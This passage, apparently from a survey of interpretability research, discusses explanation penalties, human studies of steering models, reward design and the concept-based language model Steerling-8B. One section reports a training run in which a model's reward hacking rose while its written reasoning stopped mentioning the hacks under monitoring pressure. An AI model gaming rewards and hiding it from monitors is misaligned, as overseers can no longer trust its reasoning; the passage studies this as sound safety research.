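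Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets, on subjects such as house prices, wine quality and the release years of songs. They measured how far LIME's explanation was from the model's predictions near each test case. ExpO reduced this error by 28% to 97%, depending on the dataset. It also reduced the error of a second explanation tool, MAPLE, which chooses its neighbourhoods differently. Prediction error fell on three datasets and stayed about the same on the others. For a model that predicts deaths using the records of about 9,100 hospital patients, ExpO improved the explanations by at least 50% without affecting the model's accuracy.

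For one house, the error of LIME's explanation fell from 1.15 to 0.02. The explanation also became shorter, with seven features having a noticeable effect instead of eleven. The full method needs a lot of computation when there are many features, so the researchers also tried a version that varies one random feature at a time. This version needs less computation but generally improved the explanations less.

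Plumb and colleagues describe the weight as a way to pick a point on the trade-off curve between accuracy and explanation quality. They plot such a curve for the house prices and label its points with their weights. A user who has this plot can choose a weight sensibly, but the researchers had to train models with each of those weights to draw it.

### People working with the penalized model

Plumb and colleagues then tested whether better-fitting explanations help people. They recruited 60 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to raise a model's predicted house price into a target range. Participants could change one feature at a time by a fixed amount, and after every change they saw a new explanation showing each feature's expected effect. They worked on an ordinary model and an ExpO model side by side, starting from the same house, for five rounds. The researchers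 randomized which model appeared first and hid the feature names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about houses.

The researchers excluded six participants who had taken an extreme number of steps in some round, probably by clicking at random. The remaining 54 needed an average of 8.00 steps with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). When asked which model's explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO, 11 chose the ordinary model and 15 had no preference. When asked which model's price changed as they expected, 26 chose ExpO, 11 chose the ordinary model and 17 had no preference. Most participants who preferred the ordinary model said that it let them reach the target range quickly. The researchers suggest that its erratic predictions sometimes landed there by luck.

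This is good evidence that a loss weight can produce a model whose explanations people can use. The loss did not include the number of steps, so training had not optimized the result directly. However, the participants never saw the weight, and the study doesn't show whether they could have predicted the effect of changing it. It also tested a narrow kind of understanding. A simple program that followed the explanations with no information about houses also did better with ExpO, which suggests that people benefited mainly from more accurate numbers.

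An accurate explanation may also describe an unacceptable model. If a lender's model added ten points to every woman's risk score, a linear explanation would fit it perfectly and ExpO would have nothing to penalize. The lender could at least see the ten points and correct them.

### Changing the explanation without changing the decision

A developer who penalizes an explanation hopes the model will stop using the wrong information. But the penalty can also fall because the explanation method no longer detects that the model still uses that information. Both outcomes reduce the loss, so training does not distinguish between them.

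In the digits with grey squares, the square had a shade of 255 for a zero, 230 for a one, 205 for a two and so on. In theory, a network could identify the digit from the square and still incur no penalty. It could respond to the shade in steps, with a flat stretch around each of these ten values. A slight change of shade then wouldn't affect the output for any training picture, so every marked gradient would be zero. The network of Ross and colleagues didn't do this, as its accuracy on random shades shows, but the penalty alone did not rule it out. They acknowledge that input gradients can be close to zero far from the boundary between two classes. *Right for Better Reasons*, a 2021 successor, makes a similar criticism and instead constrains influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction.

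Rieger and colleagues found a case where the gradient penalty failed. They gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time. An ordinary network reached 0.2%, because it had learned the colours instead of the shapes. The gradient penalty also left accuracy at 0.2%. Expected gradients, the method from the leukaemia study, reached 10%, but only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give the same answer every time. Contextual decomposition reached 31%, an improvement but still poor for such an easy task. All three penalties had restored accuracy to at least 97% on the grey squares, so testing only on the squares would not have revealed that two of them would fail on colours.

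Correlated inputs create another problem. If two features were always equal in the lender's past data, a penalty on one could move all its importance to the other. The explanation would change, but every past applicant would get the same score as before.

The risk is greater when the explanation is text that the model writes about itself. An input gradient follows from the model's parameters by a fixed formula, so training can change the gradient only by changing how the model responds to its inputs. Training can much more easily change what a language model writes about its reasoning without changing what the model otherwise does.

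Google measured this effect in a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task properly. During training, signs of it in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

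If the signs in the solutions give a fair count of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. Hacking had risen by about a quarter, but someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

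### Checking with a measure outside the loss

Explanation penalties help when the explanation method is faithful to the model and the developer checks the result with a measure that training did not use. Ross and colleagues could trust their result because they tested the network on random shades, and Google discovered the silent hacks by examining solutions as well as reasoning. A low penalty at the end of training is not enough to show that the model's behavior improved, because training would have reduced the penalty whether or not it did.

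Suppose the lender adds a penalty on the importance of postcodes, and the explanations then give every postcode a score near zero. The lender can shuffle the postcodes among applicants, leave everything else unchanged, and run the model again. If 20% of the decisions change, the model still depends on postcodes and the explanations are wrong. If none change, the model has stopped using the postcode column, but it may have replaced it with something closely related, such as the branch where the person applied. To detect this, the lender could compare approval rates between neighbourhoods for applicants with similar finances.

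## Studies of people reading and steering models

Only studies with people can show whether a loan officer understands a model, or whether a developer knows what a new loss weight will do to it. Shuffling postcodes can show a lender only whether the model depends on them. Studies with people need to test both reading a model, which means working out what its parts stand for, and steering it, which means changing a setting and getting the intended result. The people who tested ExpO, for example, read the model's explanations but did not change its loss weight.

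### Rebuilding a picture with sliders

Research on disentanglement usually scores a representation against the true factors and assumes that people would find a high-scoring one easier to understand. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested this assumption. (Ross and Doshi-Velez, who both took part, had also worked on the input-gradient penalty.)

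In the task, a participant sees two pictures drawn by the same decoder. One is a fixed target, and the other changes as the participant moves sliders, one for each latent dimension. The participant tries to make the pictures match, while a number on the screen shows how closely they agree. A question counts as solved at 90% agreement, or 75% for handwritten digits. After 30 or 45 seconds of active trying, the participant may move on without solving it.

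This should be harder with mixed dimensions. To enlarge a disc without changing its brightness, a participant would need to move only one slider with the readable representation but both sliders with the rotated one.

Ross and colleagues used two artificial datasets with five known factors each. One contained flat shapes that varied in shape, rotation, size and position. The other contained curves made by adding a straight line to a wave:

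x_t = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset, 15 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk tried three models: an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, and a reference model built so that each slider controlled exactly one true factor.

| Data and model | Disentanglement score | Questions solved | Difficulty, from 1 to 7 |
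|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes, reference model | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves, autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves, reference model | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

People solved more questions with the more disentangled models on both datasets, which is evidence in favour of loss weights. A variational autoencoder is a β-VAE with β fixed at 1, and people did better with it than with an autoencoder without the term that β weights. The evidence for this comparison is weaker than for the reference model. The researchers set a very strict threshold because they ran 435 statistical tests, and the variational autoencoder's results were only marginally different from the others.

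The researchers also asked three graduate students to think aloud while they worked. One of them, using the variational autoencoder for shapes, noticed that two sliders moved the shape diagonally. The model had mixed horizontal and vertical position, much as the rotated representation mixes size and brightness. The student found this confusing and had to experiment at random. With the curves, another student quickly found one slider for slope and one for height. People rated the variational autoencoder for shapes much harder to use than the one for curves, but both have a disentanglement score of 0.40, so a developer could not have seen the difference from the score alone.

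### Handwritten digits

Nobody knows the true factors of handwritten digits, so disentanglement scores aren't available for them. Ross and colleagues gave 105 people seven questions each, with 15 people for each model. With five latent dimensions, participants solved 38% of the questions for the ordinary autoencoder, 40% for the variational autoencoder, 51% for InfoGAN, which is trained to fool an adversary, and 62% for a β-TCVAE, which adds a weighted penalty on dependence between dimensions. The best result, 73%, was for a β-TCVAE also trained on labels for the digit in each picture. Participants using that model could choose the digit with a button and adjust the style with sliders.

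The β-TCVAE result suggests that a weighted penalty can help people even when the developer supplies no labels. But so few people used each model that only the difference between the ordinary autoencoder and the labelled model was clear. Part of the β-TCVAE's lead over the autoencoder could also have another explanation. The β-TCVAE rebuilt digits less accurately, so it could probably draw a narrower range of pictures, and someone moving sliders at random would hit the target sooner. Ross and colleagues point out that this can't explain all their results. The labelled model rebuilt digits more accurately than the β-TCVAE and was still easier to use, and the reference model for curves made no errors.

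Ten students did a similar task while thinking aloud, and could write a name next to each slider. Only about 20% could name any of the autoencoder's dimensions, while all could name at least one of the β-TCVAE's. But they often disagreed about the names. For one β-TCVAE slider, four students wrote "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". For the labelled model's buttons, they wrote "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit". The weighted penalty produced dimensions that seemed meaningful to each student, but only labels produced one that they consistently recognised as the same thing.

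Students who understood the sliders knew which one to move and in which direction. The others moved one slider at a time and watched the agreement number, stopping when it peaked. One student said this took so little thought that they could have held a conversation while doing it. This method was slow, and most students disliked it.

The researchers also tested ten dimensions, the number in the lender's representation. With ten dimensions instead of five, the typical participant's score with the ordinary autoencoder fell from three questions out of seven to one. With the labelled model it rose from five to six, although students who had ten dimensions felt they understood that model less well than those who had five. The autoencoder's real performance was probably even worse, because the researchers left out anyone who solved no questions. This removed 58% of the people who tried the ten-dimensional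 autoencoder and only 12% of those who tried the labelled model of the same size. The researchers also warn that a representation with tens or hundreds of sliders may overwhelm people.

A more conventional test gave a different result. Participants saw one example and had to say whether a certain dimension was low, medium or high, using other examples as a guide. On the curves, they were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the reference model, so the autoencoder looked more readable despite its mixed dimensions. Students who thought aloud compared the pictures by eye and didn't try to work out what the dimension meant, which explains the result. The reference model also had a dimension for the wave's phase, where the lowest and highest values look almost the same. Anyone who claims that people can read a model should therefore state the task those people were given.

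No participant in either test saw a loss weight, and each method used only one setting of its weight. The experiments show that people can use some of the representations that weighted losses produce, but not whether a developer could have predicted from the weight which ones people could use.

### Readable models and people's decisions

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Across several experiments with 3,800 participants, they compared models that made the same predictions but looked different. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw a linear model with all its coefficients, while others saw only its inputs and prediction.

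People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

This is a problem for both sides of the argument about loss weights. Suppose the lender replaces ten unnamed numbers with ten named risk scores, and a loan officer can now calculate every result by hand. The officer understands the model better in that sense, but may still approve a loan when the model's prediction is badly wrong. Named dimensions can make a model easier to follow without improving decisions, so the lender would have to measure the decisions separately.

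### Setting weights or moving the data

Andromeda, a tool from Virginia Tech, lets people steer a model in two ways. It draws a map of a dataset, such as animals described by size, speed and other attributes, and places similar animals close together. Each attribute has a weight ω, and the distance that the map tries to show between animals i and j is

d(i, j) = √(Σₖ ωₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²)

where xᵢₖ is animal i's value for attribute k. Suppose a zebra has size 6 and speed 8, a giraffe has size 9 and speed 7, and a rabbit has size 1 and speed 7. If both weights are 1, the zebra is 3.2 from the giraffe and 5.1 from the rabbit. If the user sets the weight on size to 0, both distances are 1.

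In Andromeda, users can move a slider for each weight and see how the map changes. They can also drag animals to where they think the animals belong and press a button. Andromeda then calculates which weights would best explain the new positions, redraws the whole map with those weights, and shows them to the user.

In an early usability study with people who weren't experts in statistics, the tool's developers found that the two methods served different, complementary purposes. Taylor, Kodali and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Differences in Insights from Interactive Dimensionality Reduction Visualizations*, compared the two methods with 152 students in an introductory statistics course. Depending on the day of their class, students got sliders, dragging, both or neither. They wrote three insights about the animals before using the tool and three more afterwards.

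Students who used sliders wrote more about attributes and more often used words such as "weight", "variable" and "increase". Those who dragged animals mentioned more individual animals and more often used "similar" and "far". So a weight can be the better control for someone who wants to think about the attributes themselves. The average number of attributes students mentioned rose from 0.85 to 2.06 across their three insights. It rose in all four groups, including the one that could only look at a fixed map, so the sliders can't explain the whole increase. Taylor and colleagues counted words and did not check whether the insights were correct. They also assigned whole classes to each version, so some of the differences could be due to the classes.

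Each method also confused users. People without a strong knowledge of the algorithm can find its parameters difficult to adjust, according to *Designing and Evaluating Object-Level Interaction to Support Human-Model Communication in Data Analysis*, a study of the tool's design. Wang, Wenskovitch and colleagues (2021) describe problems with dragging in *Bridging cognitive gaps between user and model in interactive dimension reduction*. For example, a user who drags the zebra away from the giraffe and towards the rabbit probably means that zebras are more like rabbits than giraffes. But Andromeda took account only of animals that the user had moved or highlighted, so it ignored the giraffe and the rabbit.

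Wang and colleagues gave 33 data science students the original tool and 36 an improved one, which brought the selected animals to the front and drew lines between them. The students had to form groups of animals and say which animals the calculation would use. Those with the original tool got 58% right on average, and those with the improved one got 79%. People misunderstood the control even though it seemed to need no mathematics, and better visual feedback helped them. A developer might improve a loss weight in the same way, for instance by showing how each past value affected the adversary's accuracy.

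Eight people took part in a smaller test of the map itself. Two of the four who had the original version avoided the sliders and answered questions by pointing at one animal after another. The improved version sized each animal's circle by a chosen attribute, which made the largest and smallest values easy to find, but nobody thought it explained what the map's axes meant. The axes are hard to interpret for the same reason as those of a rotated representation, because each one mixes many attributes.

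Andromeda's sliders are easier to use than the lender's loss weight, λ, because each one corresponds to a named attribute, such as size, and the user sees the new map without training a neural network. Some people struggled even with these sliders, which is a reason to expect trouble with λ, but the experiments don't show how much. They also give no reason to think that a weight is always the wrong control.

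### Experts who set rewards

Reinforcement learning is a closer comparison. A program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the developer decides how much reward each situation is worth. As with loss weights, these numbers go into a sum, and training finds whatever behaviour gives the best total. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

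They then watched 30 people design a reward for a simple game. All had training or research experience in reinforcement learning, and more than half were doctoral students. In the game, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry. Participants had an hour to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

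A simple correct reward was 1 for every step when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97% of the participants added rewards or penalties meant to guide the agent. The right behaviour was optimal under 25 of the 30 submitted rewards when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 14 when they were as far apart as possible. Overall, 53% of the participants submitted a reward that didn't describe the task.

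One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best strategy under these numbers is to stay by the water and keep drinking, even though they look reasonable as opinions about how good each situation is. If the food is nine steps away, an agent that stays by the water for 28 steps gets 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. An agent that walks to the food gets 2.7 on the way and 10 from eating for ten steps, then loses 9 walking back both hungry and thirsty, for a total of 3.7.

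Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants chose reward values by ranking how good each situation was. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time, which determines the agent's behaviour. Someone setting a loss weight could easily make a similar mistake, by asking how much a goal matters instead of what training will do with the total loss.

Trial and error didn't protect participants from this, even though they could train an agent and look at the results before submitting, and tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. Booth and colleagues also checked whether the final choice depended too much on the algorithm. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had an earlier attempt that did much better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly loose, because the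 researchers replaced the participant's own algorithm and settings, and a single large difference was enough to count. It shows that many of the rewards would not transfer well to other algorithms, but not that participants had made a poor choice for their own.

A separate computer experiment showed the same dependence on a larger scale. The researchers tried 5,196 rewards with two values of the discount factor, which sets how heavily later rewards count. The rankings of the rewards at the two values were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's coefficient of 0.07. With one reward, the agent averaged about 13,000 steps without hunger over all of training at one value and about 94,000 at the other. If a developer had learned from experience which numbers work well, changing one other setting could make most of that knowledge useless. This may be less of a problem in multi-task learning, where Royer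 and colleagues found that good loss weights carry over from small networks to large ones.

Booth and colleagues studied only one game, and the game's four numbers apply to an agent's situations rather than to the goals of a neural representation. Their participants had an easier job than the lender's developer in some ways, because they could watch what the agent did and knew exactly what counted as success. But they had only an hour, and a developer who works with the same data for months may do much better.

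### What people mean by importance

People also find it hard to put a number on how important something is to them. Suppose someone would give up $1,000 of pay for an extra day of holiday, and is comparing jobs that pay between $40,000 and $60,000 and offer between 10 and 30 days. The $20,000 difference in salary is worth as much to them as the 20-day difference in holiday, so each should have a weight of one half. If the jobs instead pay between $48,000 and $52,000, the difference in salary is worth only four days of holiday, so salary's weight should fall to 4/24, or one sixth. If the person keeps it at one half because salary matters as much to them as ever, a day of holiday will count for only $200 in the calculation.

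Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people didn't adjust their weights enough when the range of an attribute's values across the options changed. They seemed to judge how important each attribute was in general, regardless of the options in front of them.

Loss terms also have ranges, so a developer who gives two tasks equal weights because they seem equally important could make the same mistake. The comparison with jobs is limited because those people could see the options they were choosing among. A developer can measure and rescale the losses during training, but usually doesn't know how far each loss can still fall until training is over.

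### Asking people for concepts and examples

Another approach is to ask people about things they already know and let the software work out the numbers. Lage and Doshi-Velez describe such a system in *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*. It's for data with too many columns to read, such as medical records with thousands of possible codes. The user first names a few concepts and gives one or two example codes for each. The system then suggests more codes, one at a time, and the user accepts or rejects them.

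Each concept is a simple count. If A lists the codes the user has accepted for a concept, x counts how often each code appears in a patient's record, and t is a threshold, then

concept = 1 if A·x > t, and 0 otherwise

A patient might count as having insomnia if codes for insomnia or the drug trazodone appear more than once in total. A second formula makes a prediction by multiplying each concept by a coefficient and adding the results. To choose its next suggestion, the system first finds the codes that would most improve the prediction, then picks the one among them that the user seems most likely to accept, based on their earlier answers.

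Lage and Doshi-Velez frame the problem as making the best predictions under the constraint that every concept is intuitive. Only a person can check whether a concept meets this constraint. The user doesn't have to decide how much accuracy an intuitive concept is worth, as they would when setting a loss weight.

They tested the system with simulated users, who accepted any code on a list prepared in advance. The two tasks were to predict whether a restaurant had good ratings on Yelp and whether a patient with depression would get an antipsychotic drug. After ten suggestions per concept, the learned concepts agreed with the prepared ones 81% of the time on both tasks, compared with 74% and 71% for the best competing methods. (*Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (2020), another version of the work, reports 71% and 78%, which are also better than its competitors.)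 The system's predictions were less accurate than those of a random forest, which people can't read. It was right 76% of the time on the restaurants, compared with 94% for the random forest, and 60% of the time on the patients, compared with 67%.

Only one real person used the system, a psychiatrist who said that most decisions were almost instantaneous because they fitted an existing mental model. Some were harder, such as whether type II diabetes belonged under "overweight". The final version of that concept included two codes for type II diabetes and one for a diabetes drug, so a thin patient with diabetes could count as overweight. The concept's name alone would mislead a reader, but anyone who read the list of codes could find the problem and remove the diabetes codes, which would not be possible with an unnamed dimension.

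The interview shows that an expert can use such a system without knowing anything about its loss. Nobody tried to steer the same model with a loss weight, so we can't tell whether the expert understood the model better than they would have with one.

Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, reviewed ways of using people's knowledge to change a model. In one example, a public official wants projects in more populated areas to have a better chance of funding. A developer can turn this rule into new training data, restrict training to models that obey it, or add a weighted penalty for breaking it. The official supplies the rule, but the developer has to choose the penalty's weight, λ. Chen and colleagues found that earlier work had not asked people without technical training to specify such penalty terms. They suggest that it may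 be hard to show these people the relevant property of a model, and hard for them to express what they want mathematically. They also excluded the choice of settings such as λ from their review because asking these people about such settings is less intuitive.

People can steer some models more directly. Chen and colleagues describe a tool that shows experts the curves a readable model uses for each input and lets them edit the curves by hand, without retraining. People can also steer the choice of model. In one method, they predict a model's output from its explanation, and the time they take helps decide which model to prefer.

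The review explains why there may be little evidence about how well non-experts handle loss weights, but a lack of studies is not evidence that they would fail. In the experiments in this section, nobody had to change the loss weight of a neural representation and predict the result. The lender could test this fairly cheaply by training models at several values of λ, with ten random seeds for each. It could show a group of developers the adversary's accuracy at λ = 1 and λ = 10, then ask them to predict the accuracy at λ = 3 and which applicants would get a different decision. A second group could see the results for stated limits of 70% and 55% on the adversary's accuracy, and make the same predictions for a limit of 60%. The second group would probably predict the adversary's accuracy better, since it should be close to the limit. It is much less certain that they would be any better at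 predicting which applicants the lender would refuse.

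## Language models built to be readable

A developer can retrain a small lending model at several values of the loss weight λ to see its effect. Users of a large language model can't retrain it, so they need a control that works on the finished model. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, shows users named concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing", and lets them strengthen or weaken each one while the model writes. Its training loss also contains several weights, but only the developers set them.

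### A library of 33,732 concepts

A concept bottleneck needs concept labels for its training data, and people can't label more than a trillion tokens by hand. Madsen and colleagues automated the work in three stages:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model gave each passage tags such as "pokemon-battles" and "lure-use", about 14 million different tags in all.
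2. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
3. They trained a smaller model to recognise the resulting concepts, along with some labels for matters such as tone, and ran it on the whole training corpus of about 11 billion passages.

The labels are rough. A language model judge rated how clearly each assigned concept appeared in its passage, on a scale of 1 (absent) to 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). Labels from the third stage averaged 2.94.

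A language model had named the clusters, so some names might sound sensible without describing anything real. Madsen and colleagues tested this with people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only the words that are unusually common in that concept's passages. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The library's names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

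This is good evidence that the language model names lists of words at least as well as people do. But 34 concepts are only about a thousandth of the library, and the annotators judged words from the training corpus rather than the trained model's behaviour. A concept can have a good name even if the model's value for it tracks something else, as apparently happened with the "wing pattern" unit in the bird models.

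### How each score splits

Steerling starts with a block of 64 blank positions and fills them in over many steps, in any order. For each position, its main network produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h. An ordinary language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary directly from h, and a higher score makes a token more likely. Steerling first rewrites h as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Each concept has a direction, which is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, and an activation between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each position. The named part, k, is the sum of the directions of the library's concepts, each multiplied by its activation. The part u is the same kind of sum for 101,196 other concepts that the model learned without labels. The remainder, ε, is whatever k and u don't account for. The final step only multiplies and adds, so a concept's contribution to a token's score is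 its activation times a fixed number for that concept and token.

Suppose a text begins "After three missed payments, the loan went into", and two candidates for the next word are "default" and "effect". A toy version of the layer has three concepts, two of them named:

| Part of h | Contribution to "default" | Contribution to "effect" |
|---|---|---|
| Loan delinquency | 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × (−1.0) = −0.9 |
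| Formal tone | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 |
| Remainder | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Total score | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The difference of 2.5 makes "default" about 12 times as likely as "effect", since e^2.5 is about 12. If a user sets loan delinquency to zero and holds everything else fixed, the scores become 1.3 for "default" and 2.4 for "effect", which makes "effect" three times as likely as "default". The user can work this out from the table without running the model again.

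However, the split is exact only because the remainder makes up any difference, so the contributions would still add up with random directions and meaningless names. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact split can be "practically vacuous" if the remainder contributes most of the total.

### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues therefore ask for more than an exact split. They call a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

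| Condition | Requirement | What it rests on in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The explanation refers to parts of the computation that produces the output | The design of the concept layer |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an edit, within a stated tolerance | The design of the concept layer |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that type of edit | Practice with blanked-out tokens and, later, with strengthened concepts |
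| Interpretation | Each concept's description matches what its activation encodes | Concept labels and a loss term for matching them |
| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest | Training that shrinks the remainder |

They say the architecture guarantees nativeness and agreement, while the other three conditions depend on training. Leakage is a failure of interpretation. If the activation for "sports" also carried information about gender, the table of contributions would still predict the effect of changing that activation, but the name "sports" would describe only part of what it carries.

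Both of the architecture's guarantees have limits. Agreement is exact for edits at the concept layer, like the one in the toy example. But the software steers Steerling by adding a concept's direction to the network's activity at earlier layers, and later layers can transform that change in ways the table doesn't capture.

A more basic limit of nativeness is that k, u and ε always add up to h, so an unedited Steerling gives the same scores as it would if it skipped the concept layer. The concepts affect the scores only when someone edits one while holding the remainder fixed, or removes the remainder. The developers prepared the model for this by randomly removing part of the remainder during training, 10% at first and 30% later. *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release announcement, reports that removing the whole remainder from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.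 This is much better evidence that the concepts carry most of what the model needs than the fact that k, u and ε add up to h.

A forum post with the same title, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The removal test answers part of this objection, but it kept the unnamed concepts as well as the named ones, so it doesn't show how much the named ones contribute.

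The five conditions also apply only to particular explanations. These explanations can show a user that "loan delinquency" raised the score of "default", but not how the 32 layers below identified loan delinquency as the text's topic. Madsen and colleagues say that they do not claim the whole model is understandable.

### The weights in Steerling's loss

Steerling's main training loss has four terms:

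L = L_text + λ₁·L_concept + λ₂·L_rec + λ₃·L_indep

L_text measures how well the model predicts blanked-out tokens, and each of the other terms supports one of the properties above.

The concept term, L_concept, compares activations with the library's labels. The labels apply to passages, not to single tokens, so the model first computes the probability that a concept appears at least once in the passage. If the concept's activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The loss for that concept is then 0.45 if the passage is labeled with it and 1.02 if it isn't.

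The reconstruction term, L_rec, is the squared distance between u and what remains of h after subtracting the named concepts. Reducing it trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss, which leaves less of h unexplained. The independence term, L_indep, penalizes correlation between the named and unnamed parts to keep the unnamed concepts from repeating the named ones. Madsen and colleagues consider a penalty on correlation sufficient because the output layer is linear. But as with concept whitening, uncorrelated parts can still share information.

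Steerling's developers set all three loss weights to 1.0. They report testing many other design choices, but not the weights. Equal weights don't give the terms equal influence, because the terms have different scales. At the end of the second training stage, the concept loss, averaged over tens of thousands of concepts, was 0.002, while the independence loss was about 1.5. The developers also let the reconstruction and independence terms adjust only the part of the network that computes the unnamed concepts, which limits the damage those two terms can do. Steerling therefore shows that one setting of the weights can produce a usable model, but not whether another setting would have made it more readable or what a developer should expect from changing the weights.

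The developers' tests on smaller models, with about 1.5 billion parameters, show that other choices mattered a great deal. To limit leakage, training sometimes replaced the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones. A judging model rated how well the concepts' names matched the tokens they favoured. The average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 when the developers kept making this replacement half the time, but it stalled near 2.6 when they phased the replacement out early, although the model predicted text equally well. In the full-size model they phased it out only in the second stage, and the rating stayed at about 3.8.

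Another test trained a model without the remainder, so all of its output had to pass through concepts. Accuracy at choosing the most likely continuation of a text fell from about 36% to 31%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the developers kept the remainder. The remainder may help mainly during training, which would explain why the finished model does well without it, but nobody has tested this.

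Tests on small models were also a poor guide to at least one setting. A schedule that gradually blanked out more of the text looked slightly better in those tests. In the full run, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak while this schedule was in use. The second stage, which used a different schedule and better data, raised the score from about 30% to 46%.

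### What readability cost

The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters. With the same library, the layer would make up about 89% of a model whose main network had 10 million parameters, and less than 1% of one the size of today's largest models.

Madsen and colleagues measured the layer's effect on performance by training families of smaller models with and without it and fitting trends to their losses. They conclude that the layer shifts the trend by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale. The trend predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is fairly close, given that Steerling was trained with about 250 times the largest compute budget behind the trend. But each trend rests on only four budgets, and the full-size comparison is with models from other developers.

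Those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation. On seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size. In relative terms, Steerling's average was about 11% lower, close to the 10% gap that Madsen and colleagues emphasize. Steerling beat two of the older models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B, but was far behind the best, OLMo 2, which averaged 67.3%. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6%, about 26% below the 45.4% average of five similar models. Less computation, different data and the concept layer could each explain part of either gap, but these comparisons can't separate their effects.

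Guide Labs also has a commercial interest in these results. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced an invitation-only platform that runs on Steerling-8B.

The developers measure how much the concepts explain by adding the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions and dividing by the total, which also includes the remainder. Steerling scored 87.6% before instruction training and 89.3% after it, but these percentages don't separate named concepts from unnamed ones. In the toy example, the score for "default" would be 90%, although the named concepts contribute only 75%. The finished model can use up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones for each token, so most of the concepts behind a word may be unnamed.

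### Steering by name

A user who wants more of a concept chooses its name and a strength. To test this control, Madsen and colleagues took 72 random concepts and had a judging model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept and for its quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
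| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the first training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

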